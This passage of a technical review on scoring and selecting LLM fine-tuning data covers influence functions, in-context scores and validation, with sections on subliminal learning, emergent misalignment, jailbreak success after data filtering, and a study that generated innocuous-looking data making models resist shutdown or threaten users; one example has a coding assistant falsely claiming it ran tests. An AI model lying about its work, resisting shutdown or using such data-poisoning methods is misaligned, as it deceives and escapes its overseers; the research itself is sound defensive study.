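| Corrupted, top 5% by ICA | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Corrupted, half of each batch by GREATS | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Corrupted, half of each batch by ICA | 80.2 | 80.5 |

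One-shot scores repaired much of the damage, but the models still did worse than with no fine-tuning. ICA weights brought both models close to the result for clean data. These are again single runs, so the differences between ICA, RHO-Loss and GREATS are mostly too small to rank the three methods.

In the main experiments, the training data included the anchors. This could favour ICA, because an anchor's nearest neighbour in the anchor set may be the anchor itself. The prompt would then contain the exact answer, and the anchor would receive a very high weight. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the Yahoo experiment without training on the anchors. ICA's win rate against one-shot scoring rose to 71.3% with LLaMA-3-8B and 67.0% with Qwen-3-8B, so its advantage didn't depend on training on them.

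But the anchors were extremely valuable as training data. These are the perplexities of LLaMA-3-8B on the sports questions in the test set:

| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Other topics, no reweighting | 26.77 |
| Other topics, weighted by ICA | 14.05 |
| The 3,000 sports anchors alone | 12.40 |
| Other topics and anchors, no reweighting | 16.71 |
| Other topics and anchors, weighted by ICA | 11.23 |

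Training on the 3,000 anchors alone worked better than using them to weight a much larger set of examples on other topics. Doing both worked best, and the same was true for Qwen-3-8B. A developer with this many good anchors should probably use them for both training and scoring, and keep a separate set of examples for testing.

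## Predicting behaviour rather than loss

All the scores so far measure the probability a model assigns to answers that somebody else wrote. Anyone worried about deceit or compliance with harmful requests needs to predict the model's behaviour, meaning what it writes itself, because a trait can change a great deal while the average loss hardly changes.

Part of the reason is that the loss is averaged over tokens and anchors. Suppose an anchor pairs a harmful request with a 100-token refusal. Training lowers the probability that the model starts its answer with the refusal's first token from 90% to 40%, and leaves the other 99 tokens as predictable as before. The loss on the anchor rises by only 0.008, but the model refuses less than half as often. If ten anchors out of 1,000 are like this one and the loss on the rest doesn't change, the average loss over the set rises by 0.00008.

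Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, measured a real case. They studied subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait writes data that never mention it, and a "student" model trained on the data picks the trait up anyway. Their teacher had instructions to love a particular animal and wrote sequences of numbers. They then searched for system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that made those numbers as probable as possible, and asked the prompted model about its favourite animal:

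| System prompt | Loss on the number sequences | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 4% |
| Found by GBDA (mostly gibberish) | 0.452 | 9% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.449 | 38% |
| Found by SALVE, their own method | 0.437 | 88% |
| The teacher's actual instructions | 0.410 | 98% |

The first drop in loss, of 0.071, came with a five-point change in behaviour, and a further drop of 0.015 came with a 79-point change. These are averages over several runs, so LARGO's 38% combines runs that found the animal with runs that didn't. The experiment changed the prompt, not the weights. Still, anyone using the number sequences as an anchor set could barely have told from the loss which prompt changes the model's preferences.

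Loss and behaviour can also diverge during training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers shifted the internal activations of teacher models towards a trait, then trained student models on the teachers' data. This lowered the students' loss on such data whether or not they went on to show the trait. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so their success on the task did not indicate when the misalignment would start.

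### Anchors made of paired answers

A better anchor for a behaviour has two answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour ($a^+$) and one that doesn't ($a^-$). The quantity to track is the difference between their log-probabilities, averaged over the anchors:

$$\Phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\log p(a_j^{+}\mid q_j;\theta)-\log p(a_j^{-}\mid q_j;\theta)\big]$$

A candidate's score is the change in Φ after a training step on it. Suppose the anchor asks a coding assistant whether it ran the tests, which it didn't. The table gives the total log-probabilities of a false answer and an honest one, each ten tokens long, before training and after a step on either of two candidates:

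| | False answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| After a step on A | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| After a step on B | −16 | −14 | −2 |

Both candidates make the honest answer more probable, perhaps because both teach the model to give short, plain replies. Both would therefore score as helpful on an ordinary anchor with the honest answer as its reference. They also make the false answer more probable, so both would score as harmful on an anchor with only the false answer. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers distinguishes A from B. The honest answer was about 150 times as probable as the false one before training, about 400 times after training on A, and only about seven times after training on B.

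With gradients, the same score is a dot product with the behaviour's gradient minus a dot product with its opposite:

$$\Phi(\theta')-\Phi(\theta)\approx\eta\,\big[\nabla\ell(a^{+})-\nabla\ell(a^{-})\big]\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here ℓ is the total loss of an answer, and the brackets denote the average over the anchors. The effect of anything the two answers share, such as the topic, largely cancels. Differences unrelated to the behaviour still affect the result, so the answers should match in length and style.

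Paired anchors are still only a proxy for behaviour, because a model can lie in many ways and the anchor tracks one of them. Deceit, harmful advice and other kinds of misconduct also need separate anchors. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment on a standard set of questions can misbehave in quite different ways.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used a contrastive score of this kind to create harmful data. The datasets were meant to look like ordinary fine-tuning data but make a model resist shutdown, threaten users, recommend self-harm or show one of five other behaviours. In one of their four methods, a language model rewrites the answers in real fine-tuning data and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each example that depends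 on how much one training step on it would raise Φ. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on sets of about 150 examples, tested it on 75 to 96 questions per behaviour, and had another model judge the answers.

The method worked consistently across the eight behaviours, so generating training examples to raise a contrastive score can change what a model writes. But the reference answers were written for the same questions that later served as the test, which makes success easier. The increases in behaviour were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data again. Generating such examples is also easier than ranking existing ones that barely affect the score.

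### Concept Influence

The influence function can replace the anchor loss with any quantity that has a gradient. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with the strength of a concept inside the model. They start from a concept vector *v*, a direction in the model's activations that separates, say, "evil" answers from ordinary ones. If $a_l(x)$ is the activation at layer *l* for a test input *x*, the strength of the concept is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a_l(x)$, and the score is

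$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

With this sign, a positive score means that training on *z* should strengthen the concept. Concept Influence is meant to find examples that share the trait, whereas an ordinary influence function might find examples that only share the wording of one answer. In one test, a model's answer gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The top-ranked examples were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking when ranked by influence functions, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when ranked by Concept Influence.

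Kowal and colleagues also derive two much faster scores. They drop the inverse Hessian and the terms that link activations to weights, which leaves the dot product of *v* with the gradient at the activation. They then replace that gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer *y* and for the answer *y′* that the model would have given itself:

$$v\cdot\big[a_l(q,y)-a_l(q,y')\big]$$

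This is the projection difference. Dropping the second term as well gives the vector filter, which needs only one forward pass per example. Nothing guarantees that the discarded terms are small, so the case for the faster scores depends on experiments. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, Concept Influence 1,170 and influence functions 1,161. The last two figures exclude the time to estimate the inverse Hessian.

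The main test used four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, respectively. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and ranked the examples with all four methods. They then removed different shares from the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had a language model rate the new models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

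Behaviour changed in the predicted direction. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the ratings, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on all the examples. Qwen's evil rating was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about ten times as high after training on only the selected part.

Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for evil in Qwen. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the wrong answers don't look evil. The projection difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical data. On Llama, all the methods that use a concept vector did better than influence functions. The vector seems to matter more than the Hessian, at least when the bad examples resemble the behaviour.

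Concept Influence and the influence functions took their test inputs from the worst answers of the model already fine-tuned on the bad data, so they explain a problem after it has appeared. Because the two faster scores need only the original model, a developer could use them before fine-tuning.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. With only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the instruction score was again 67 and the evil rating was 0.8. This is a good result for the method that needs the least compute, but ratings this close to zero on a 100-point scale make it hard to tell the methods apart.

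### Tracing weakened safety to training documents

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make it easier to get harmful answers from a model. *Follow the Gradient* looks for the documents responsible, using a simplified form of LoRIF's compressed gradients. This form leaves out the curvature correction and back-propagates through only the last four blocks of the network. Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

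The first experiment concerns emergent misalignment. The candidates were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The anchors were harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, written by models fine-tuned on the insecure code. If gradients connect the insecure code to the harmful answers, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

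The connection was missing before fine-tuning, when the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so a developer would have learned almost nothing by scoring the code in advance. The signal also did not transfer reliably between models. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, which means the secure code usually scored as more harmful than the insecure code. The experiment did not test whether the highest-scoring examples did the most damage, because nobody removed the flagged code or retrained a model.

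The second experiment did test removal. The anchors were 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests with safe and unsafe replies. The researchers scored Tulu 3 with a Qwen model of only 0.6 billion parameters, removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and called the rest SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four other models on it, three times each. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of nonsense to a harmful request, got a harmful answer:

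| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by an older gradient filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The abstract's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative to the starting rate, and amounts to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. The reductions were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points, against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed about the same, as did the rate at which the models refused harmless requests. The models had therefore not simply learned to refuse more.

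This is the best evidence so far that a gradient score can find harmless-looking data that affect safety. The result held for four models that were not involved in the scoring, and random removal did not help the three smaller ones. But the size of the advantage depends on how much data is removed. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it removed 10%, which lowered the attack's success rate to 35.0%. The gradient filter's best was 30.3%, so its lead is 4.7 points when each method uses its best setting, compared with 8.7 in the table. Removing 40% with the gradient filter raised the rate back to 39.0%, no better than training on the full dataset.

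One likely reason for that reversal is that the anchors show only one side of the behaviour. Unsafe answers and refusals respond to the same kinds of request, so their gradients may be similar in some respects. The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that help teach models when to refuse, and the discarded examples included plain refusals. Paired anchors should help with this, although the older gradient filter in the table, which uses pairs and subtracts similarity to safe answers from similarity to unsafe ones, did worse than SafeTulu on every model. That filter also compared each document with two overall averages, while SafeTulu grouped its anchors into clusters, so the comparison doesn't show whether pairing helped or hurt.

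### In-context and reverse scores on behaviour

Nobody appears to have tested the golden score on deceit, harmful compliance, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. The closest work uses a reverse in-context score. Its method, logit-linear selection, comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They describe a behaviour in a system prompt *s*, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and measure how much it raises the log-probability of a training answer *y* to a question *q*:

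$$\Delta(q,y)=\log p(y\mid s,q)-\log p(y\mid q)$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio in LAMDAS, with a written prompt in place of the trained prefix. Their main version scores pairs of preferred and rejected answers by subtracting the rejected answer's Δ from the preferred answer's, then trains a new model on the highest-scoring pairs.

Most of the selected pairs have no visible connection with the behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by treating the log-probability of an answer as approximately a dot product between a vector for the question and answer and a vector for the system prompt. Earlier work had tested this approximation on real models. Under it, each training example points slightly towards or away from the behaviour. Suppose every selected example has a component of 0.01 in the behaviour's direction and a component of length 1 in some random other direction.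 In a sum of 100 examples, the behaviour's component is 1 and the random components add up to a length of about 10. With 10,000 examples, both are about 100, and with a million, the behaviour's component is about ten times as large as the rest.

Models trained on the selected pairs did acquire the behaviours. They answered in Spanish although the data contained none, expressed a fondness for particular animals or took on the persona of an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* also reports that a subset selected with one model affected models with different architectures. The golden score lacks this kind of test, in which a model is trained on only the flagged data and its behaviour is then checked for changes. The results show that a score from prompting can pick out thousands of examples that together shift a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, although any single example's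 score could still be mostly noise.

The method is less reliable on ordinary fine-tuning data with one answer per question. Ye and colleagues used it to select one dataset for each of their eight behaviours, and only four of the datasets made the behaviour more common than in the untrained model. Aden-Ali and colleagues had expected something like this, because the examples in such a dataset tend to point in a shared direction of their own, so the unwanted parts don't cancel. Subtracting a rejected answer removes much of what the examples share.

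A reverse score can also detect a trait that training would not pass on. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal from data that left the student's preferences unchanged. The trait did transfer when they trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, or added some meaningless tokens to its system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when all the weights were trained. A score computed from only the data and the original model cannot account for these training choices.

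Searching the training text for a trait is no substitute for measuring the text's effect on an anchor set. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can pass to a student through faithful paraphrases in which a keyword search finds nothing, even when the text expresses the opposite preference. A narrow anchor set can also miss part of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students' preference for colours similar to the teacher's favourite often increased, so an anchor set limited to emerald would miss a shift towards other greens.

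### Forecasts made before training

Several groups have tried to predict side effects without an anchor loss. Ye and colleagues gave 64 of their datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right 86% of the time.

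The 86% overstates the language model's skill, because two thirds of the datasets made the model resist being shut down. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the human experts. When the only correct answer was the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause, the language model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly which of a model's other values change when developers train it to follow one. They trained four base models on each of 49 values separately, using two training methods, and measured the effect on 66 values in situations where two values conflict. They then checked how well the similarity between two values predicted the effect of training on one of them.

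Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between concept vectors, computed from the model's activations on answers that follow or violate each value, reached about 0.45, which would put roughly 65% of pairs of effects in the right order. This fits the Concept Influence experiments, where activations also carried information that the wording did not. Each dataset had several thousand examples and was built to teach one value, so its effect is much easier to predict than that of a single example from a mixed pool.

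Even an accurate forecast may hold only for the model it was made with. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched back and forth as pretraining went on. Ye and colleagues had more encouraging results: 72% of their datasets also caused the intended behaviour in all five other models they tried. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects none of their three automated auditors had guessed.

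### Why an example in the prompt can mislead

A training step on a bad example always pushes the model towards producing the example's answer, but when the same example is in a prompt, the model may respond to it rather than imitate it. A model with safety training may refuse to continue after dangerous medical advice, or point out that the advice is wrong. This makes a harmful answer to the next question less probable, so the in-context score is too low. A model without such training may copy the pattern instead, which makes the score too high.

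*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives the most direct evidence. Tulu 3 models had picked up a habit of rejecting true statements about inventions, because their training data contained many short questions in a similar style that were answered with a rejection. When the researchers put some of those training examples in the prompt, the model rejected true statements significantly less often than with no examples. Even with ten examples of the bad habit, the rate was lower than with a single example of good behaviour. This is probably because the model had learned the habit for short questions on their own, and any text before the question made the situation less familiar.

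The golden score's rule would get the sign wrong for this habit. Its baseline has no example in the prompt, so the examples that taught the habit would appear to weaken it. The rule might still rank the candidates correctly, because examples of rejection led to more rejections than examples of acceptance did once the prompt already contained something. A developer who wants to use in-context scores to predict behaviour should therefore probably compare each candidate with a neutral example of similar length, not with an empty prompt. However, the model in this experiment had already trained on the examples, and a model that had never seen them might react differently.

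*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which fine-tuning on well-behaved examples from one domain led models to misbehave in another, where the same conduct was inappropriate. Placing well-behaved examples from the second domain in the prompt almost eliminated the problem in most cases. Evidently, a model can use the prompt to recognise which situation it is in, and fine-tuning can blur the distinction between situations. An in-context score would have trouble detecting this kind of harm, because each candidate in the prompt comes with its own context.

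Emergent misalignment is probably the hardest case. Putting one piece of insecure code before a question about marriage is unlikely to change the model's answer, but thousands of training steps on such code can change how it answers everything. A one-step score has a milder form of the same problem, because the misalignment appears late in training. *Follow the Gradient* found no useful signal in either original model and a clear one only in the fine-tuned Mistral model, so a developer may have to do a short trial run before any of these scores can be used as a warning.

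## Testing a ranking before relying on it

A developer can test any of these rankings with ordinary training runs before selecting data with it. The same procedure works for in-context, gradient and reverse scores:

1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as accuracy on a task or the rate of a behaviour, and set aside test examples that play no part in the scoring.
2. Train on a few dozen random subsets of the pool and check whether the scores predict which subsets do better.
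3. Train on equal numbers of examples from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and see whether the outcome changes steadily.
4. Compare the top of the ranking with several random selections, the longest answers, the examples most similar to the anchors, and the model with no further training. Count the compute spent on scoring.
5. Look at the top examples for unusual lengths, a shared format and near-copies, then repeat the comparison after evening these out.

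Small models can probably do much of this work, since they tend to respond to whole datasets much as large ones do.

### Removing one example or half the data

Leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again with one example removed, measures the effect that an influence function tries to estimate, but training noise usually hides it. Suppose removing an example changes the anchor loss by 0.0001, while runs that differ only in their random seed vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. A developer would need 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. Sindlinger and colleagues add that leave-one-out tests tend to miss group effects. If ten examples contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes little.

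Removing a random half of the data gives a much larger signal. If the pool has 10,000 examples whose effects simply add up, and those effects have a standard deviation of 0.0001, the totals for random halves have a standard deviation of 0.005, which is two and a half times the noise from a single run. Every run also tests all the scores at once, because each example appears in about half the subsets.

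The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the measure in the earlier comparison of LoRIF with EK-FAC, summarises such a test. For an anchor *a* and random subsets *S*, it is

$$\text{LDS}(a)=\operatorname{rank\,corr}_S\Big(\sum_{z\in S} s(z,a),\; -L(a;\theta(S))\Big)$$

The predicted benefit of a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, and researchers average the result over anchors. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 random halves of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It tests every method on the same fine-tuned GPT-2 models, so testing another method requires no further training runs.

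A case with four candidates shows the calculation. Without any of them the anchor loss is 2.00. On their own, A lowers it by 0.06, B by 0.05, C by 0.03 and D by 0.01, and the scores predict each of these effects exactly. But A and B are near-copies, so together they lower the loss by only 0.065. These are the results for every subset of two:

| Subset | Predicted fall | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
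|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.11 | 1.935 | 1 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.09 | 1.910 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.08 | 1.920 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.07 | 1.930 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 0.06 | 1.940 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.04 | 1.960 | 6 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35) = 0.66. Every individual score is correct, but the two highest-scoring candidates make only the fourth-best pair.

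Training noise lowers the LDS further, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and each subset gets *R* training runs, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

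The measured λ was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset. With one run per subset, a true correlation of 0.60 would therefore appear as 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on WikiText-2. Five runs per subset would raise these to 0.46 and 0.58. LDS values from different experiments are comparable only if the noise is similar.

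Training more times on each subset reduces the noise but leaves less compute for additional subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between the paired runs, and correct for it. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-run protocol with two to five times fewer runs. They also corrected a bias in the rank correlation that arises with few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

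### From random subsets to selected ones

A good LDS doesn't guarantee a good selection, because the LDS is measured on random halves of the pool, and the top 5% of a ranking may not resemble the pool as those halves do. The ranking therefore also needs a test on the kind of subset the developer will use.

Nayak and colleagues tested rankings by sorting candidates by their similarity to the anchors, dividing them into ten bands, and training Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the anchors rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest. With two embedding methods, the loss barely followed the ranking, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

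In the closest band, examples chosen with an off-the-shelf embedding model led to better task performance than those chosen with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher anchor loss. One reason may be that the loss was measured on the same few anchors that guided the selection. Lower loss on eight mathematics questions may reflect a good match to those questions more than an ability to solve new ones.

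A test can also compare whole datasets. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five student models on each teacher's solutions. They repeated all 55 pairings three times and checked which scores, computed before training, predicted the students' accuracy.

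The average loss that a student gave to a teacher's solutions was a poor predictor of the student's accuracy. For six of the teachers paired with Qwen-2.5-7B, the rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy works out at only 0.26. The student probably learned little from very predictable solutions and found very surprising ones hard to learn from. A much better predictor was the average rank of the solutions' tokens in the student's predictions divided by their average loss, with a correlation averaging 0.86 across the five students. This ratio is low when solutions contain unlikely tokens that are still among the student's top choices. It uses no anchors, so the result is not evidence for anchor-set scoring, but the same test would work just as well for a golden score averaged over each dataset.

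### Length

Longer answers can make a selection of training examples look better than it is. In the Alpaca experiments, Li and colleagues measured the average length of the fine-tuned models' answers on AlpacaEval. It was 241 after training on examples with golden scores of 0.5 or below, 396 after training on all of Alpaca, 519 after training on examples with scores above 0.8, and 617 after training on those with scores above 0.85. The original AlpacaEval judge tends to prefer longer answers, so part of the reported improvement may come from length.

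Length can't fully explain the differences in win rate. The model whose answers had an average length of 617 won less often than the one whose answers averaged 519, and LLaMA without fine-tuning averaged 2,980 but won less than 1% of the time. But among models that do answer the question, longer answers could easily raise the win rate by a few points.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then removes the part due to length. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The golden score's win rates are all uncorrected.

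The correction can go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes a better one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares both kinds of win rate with human preferences for three sets of answers by GPT-4:

| Style of answer | Human judges | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
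| Written for quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Here the original win rate was closer to human judgement every time. Comparing answers with reference answers of similar length worked better than either win rate and came within about one point of the human results. A developer could report both win rates and treat a gain that appears in only one as doubtful.

The length of the training examples needs a separate check. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. A Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on them did better than one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had chosen and edited by hand. GPT-4 preferred the first model's answers 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3%, with the rest ties. The two models' answers were similar in length, so GPT-4's preference for long answers doesn't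 explain the result. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred the model trained on the longest examples to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons.

A selection method isn't worth its compute if it can't beat simply picking the longest answers. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects data for models that handle images and text, includes this baseline because it takes almost no compute. A direct test of the golden score would compare its top 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest. A developer can also compare candidates only with others of similar length, as ToV does with its bins.

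Some methods have the opposite bias. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested IFD, which scores an example by how little its question helps the model predict its answer, and found that the instructions it chose averaged only 42 tokens. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, a model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by IFD had an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.4, compared with 43.2 for balanced random selection, but it scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for random selection. A developer who relied only on the AlpacaEval judge would have chosen the IFD data and missed the drop on SQuAD.

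### Answer format

Earlier results suggested that the golden score partly measures whether a candidate demonstrates the right format. Gradient scores appear to have the same weakness. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting five benchmarks in seven answer formats, so that any two datasets could share the questions, the format, both or neither. The formats included true or false, a choice between four letters, and JSON, a structured text format used by software.

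The gradients of 64 examples from each dataset were compared on eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise within each dataset, different benchmarks in the same format had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4. Two versions of the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about zero. This pattern held from early pretraining to the finished models.

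The problem may be less severe for ordinary instruction data than in this experiment. When the whole answer is a single letter, the gradient comes from one token and can reflect little of the subject. Paragraph-length answers contain much more of the task's content.

Yet Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the examples that LESS selected from a pool of 270,000. When the target was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TyDiQA. Matching the format can raise a benchmark score, so this is not always a fault, but it is one if the developer wants the model to learn a skill and it learns only the answer format.

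If the golden score and the gradient dot product are both sensitive to format, that would help explain why they agree on Alpaca, and their agreement would be weaker evidence for either method. A better check is to rewrite the anchors in another format, score the candidates again and count how many of the top examples stay at the top.

Adding distractors is another way to expose this confound. For the toxicity test in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then added safe examples similar in style to the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, LESS's score (the area under the precision–recall curve) fell from 0.63 to 0.37 because it ranked refusals highly along with the harmful answers they resembled. The score of WildGuard, the harmfulness classifier, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

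Shared words can mislead in the same way when the task is to trace a fact. DATE-LM therefore replaces names in the supporting evidence, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that the evidence no longer matches the question word for word. This removes BM25's usual advantage. With Pythia-1b, BM25 found 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 50% for LESS. But on Llama-3.1-8B, similarity of internal representations did as well as the best gradient method.

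### Redundancy

Near-copies like A and B in the four-candidate example are common at the top of real rankings, because whatever raises one copy's score raises the others'. A sign of this problem is that the selection improves little as it grows, or does worse than a random one even though each of its examples scores high.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes judging a set of examples together, without retraining. The method tries to reproduce a test example's gradient as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients. The score, in decibels, compares the squared length of the test gradient with the squared error of the reproduction. A near-copy of an example already in the set adds little to the score, because the set already contains a similar gradient.

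They fine-tuned three models of up to 1 billion parameters on Tulu 3 and tested selections of ten examples. The most influential examples according to LESS and DataInf scored about −22 decibels, which means the squared error was over 150 times the squared length of the gradient. Random examples scored −2.6, and the least influential scored −0.1. BM25's top matches scored 22.

Much of the gap in score between the least influential examples and the top-ranked ones probably reflects the size of their gradients, so these results don't show that uninfluential examples are the most useful. The weights have to add up to 1, so the method can't shrink a gradient that is too large. A set of examples with no gradient would score exactly zero, and the least influential examples scored close to that. BM25's high score may come from test examples that have near-copies in the training data.

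Schoenegger and Roth also checked the measure by training for one step on each selection and comparing the result with a step on random examples. The score's correlation with how much the step supported the model's original answer was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above zero decibels. The measure can therefore help compare sets that are already relevant, but it can't replace a training run.

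They reduce redundancy with a facility-location rule, which measures how well a selected set *S* covers the available examples *V*:

$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in S}\operatorname{sim}(i,j)$$

Each example counts only its closest match in the selection, so adding a second copy barely changes the total. Schoenegger and Roth take the 100 top-ranked examples and repeatedly add the one with the best combination of influence and extra coverage. This raised the scores of the gradient-based selections by a few decibels, but they stayed far below zero.

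A simpler remedy is to cluster the pool and take the best-scoring examples from each cluster. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* reports that this raised average performance in six of eight comparisons. The largest gains, 3.2 and 4.9 points, came with a method that picks the highest-loss examples. Even then, the results only reached the range of random selections, which are already diverse. Filling half of the selection at random, as Jain and colleagues do, serves the same purpose.

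### Random and embedding baselines

No large comparison in this area has tested Nuggets' golden score. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* left out Nuggets, which would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100 GPUs. Ivison and colleagues cite Nuggets but don't test it, and DATE-LM includes no in-context scores. The comparisons do include LESS, and DATE-LM also tests gradient dot products, DataInf and EK-FAC on toxicity and fact tracing.

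*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* compares six methods with five separate random selections, each of 10,000 examples. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives average scores over benchmarks of reasoning, coding, knowledge and instruction following:

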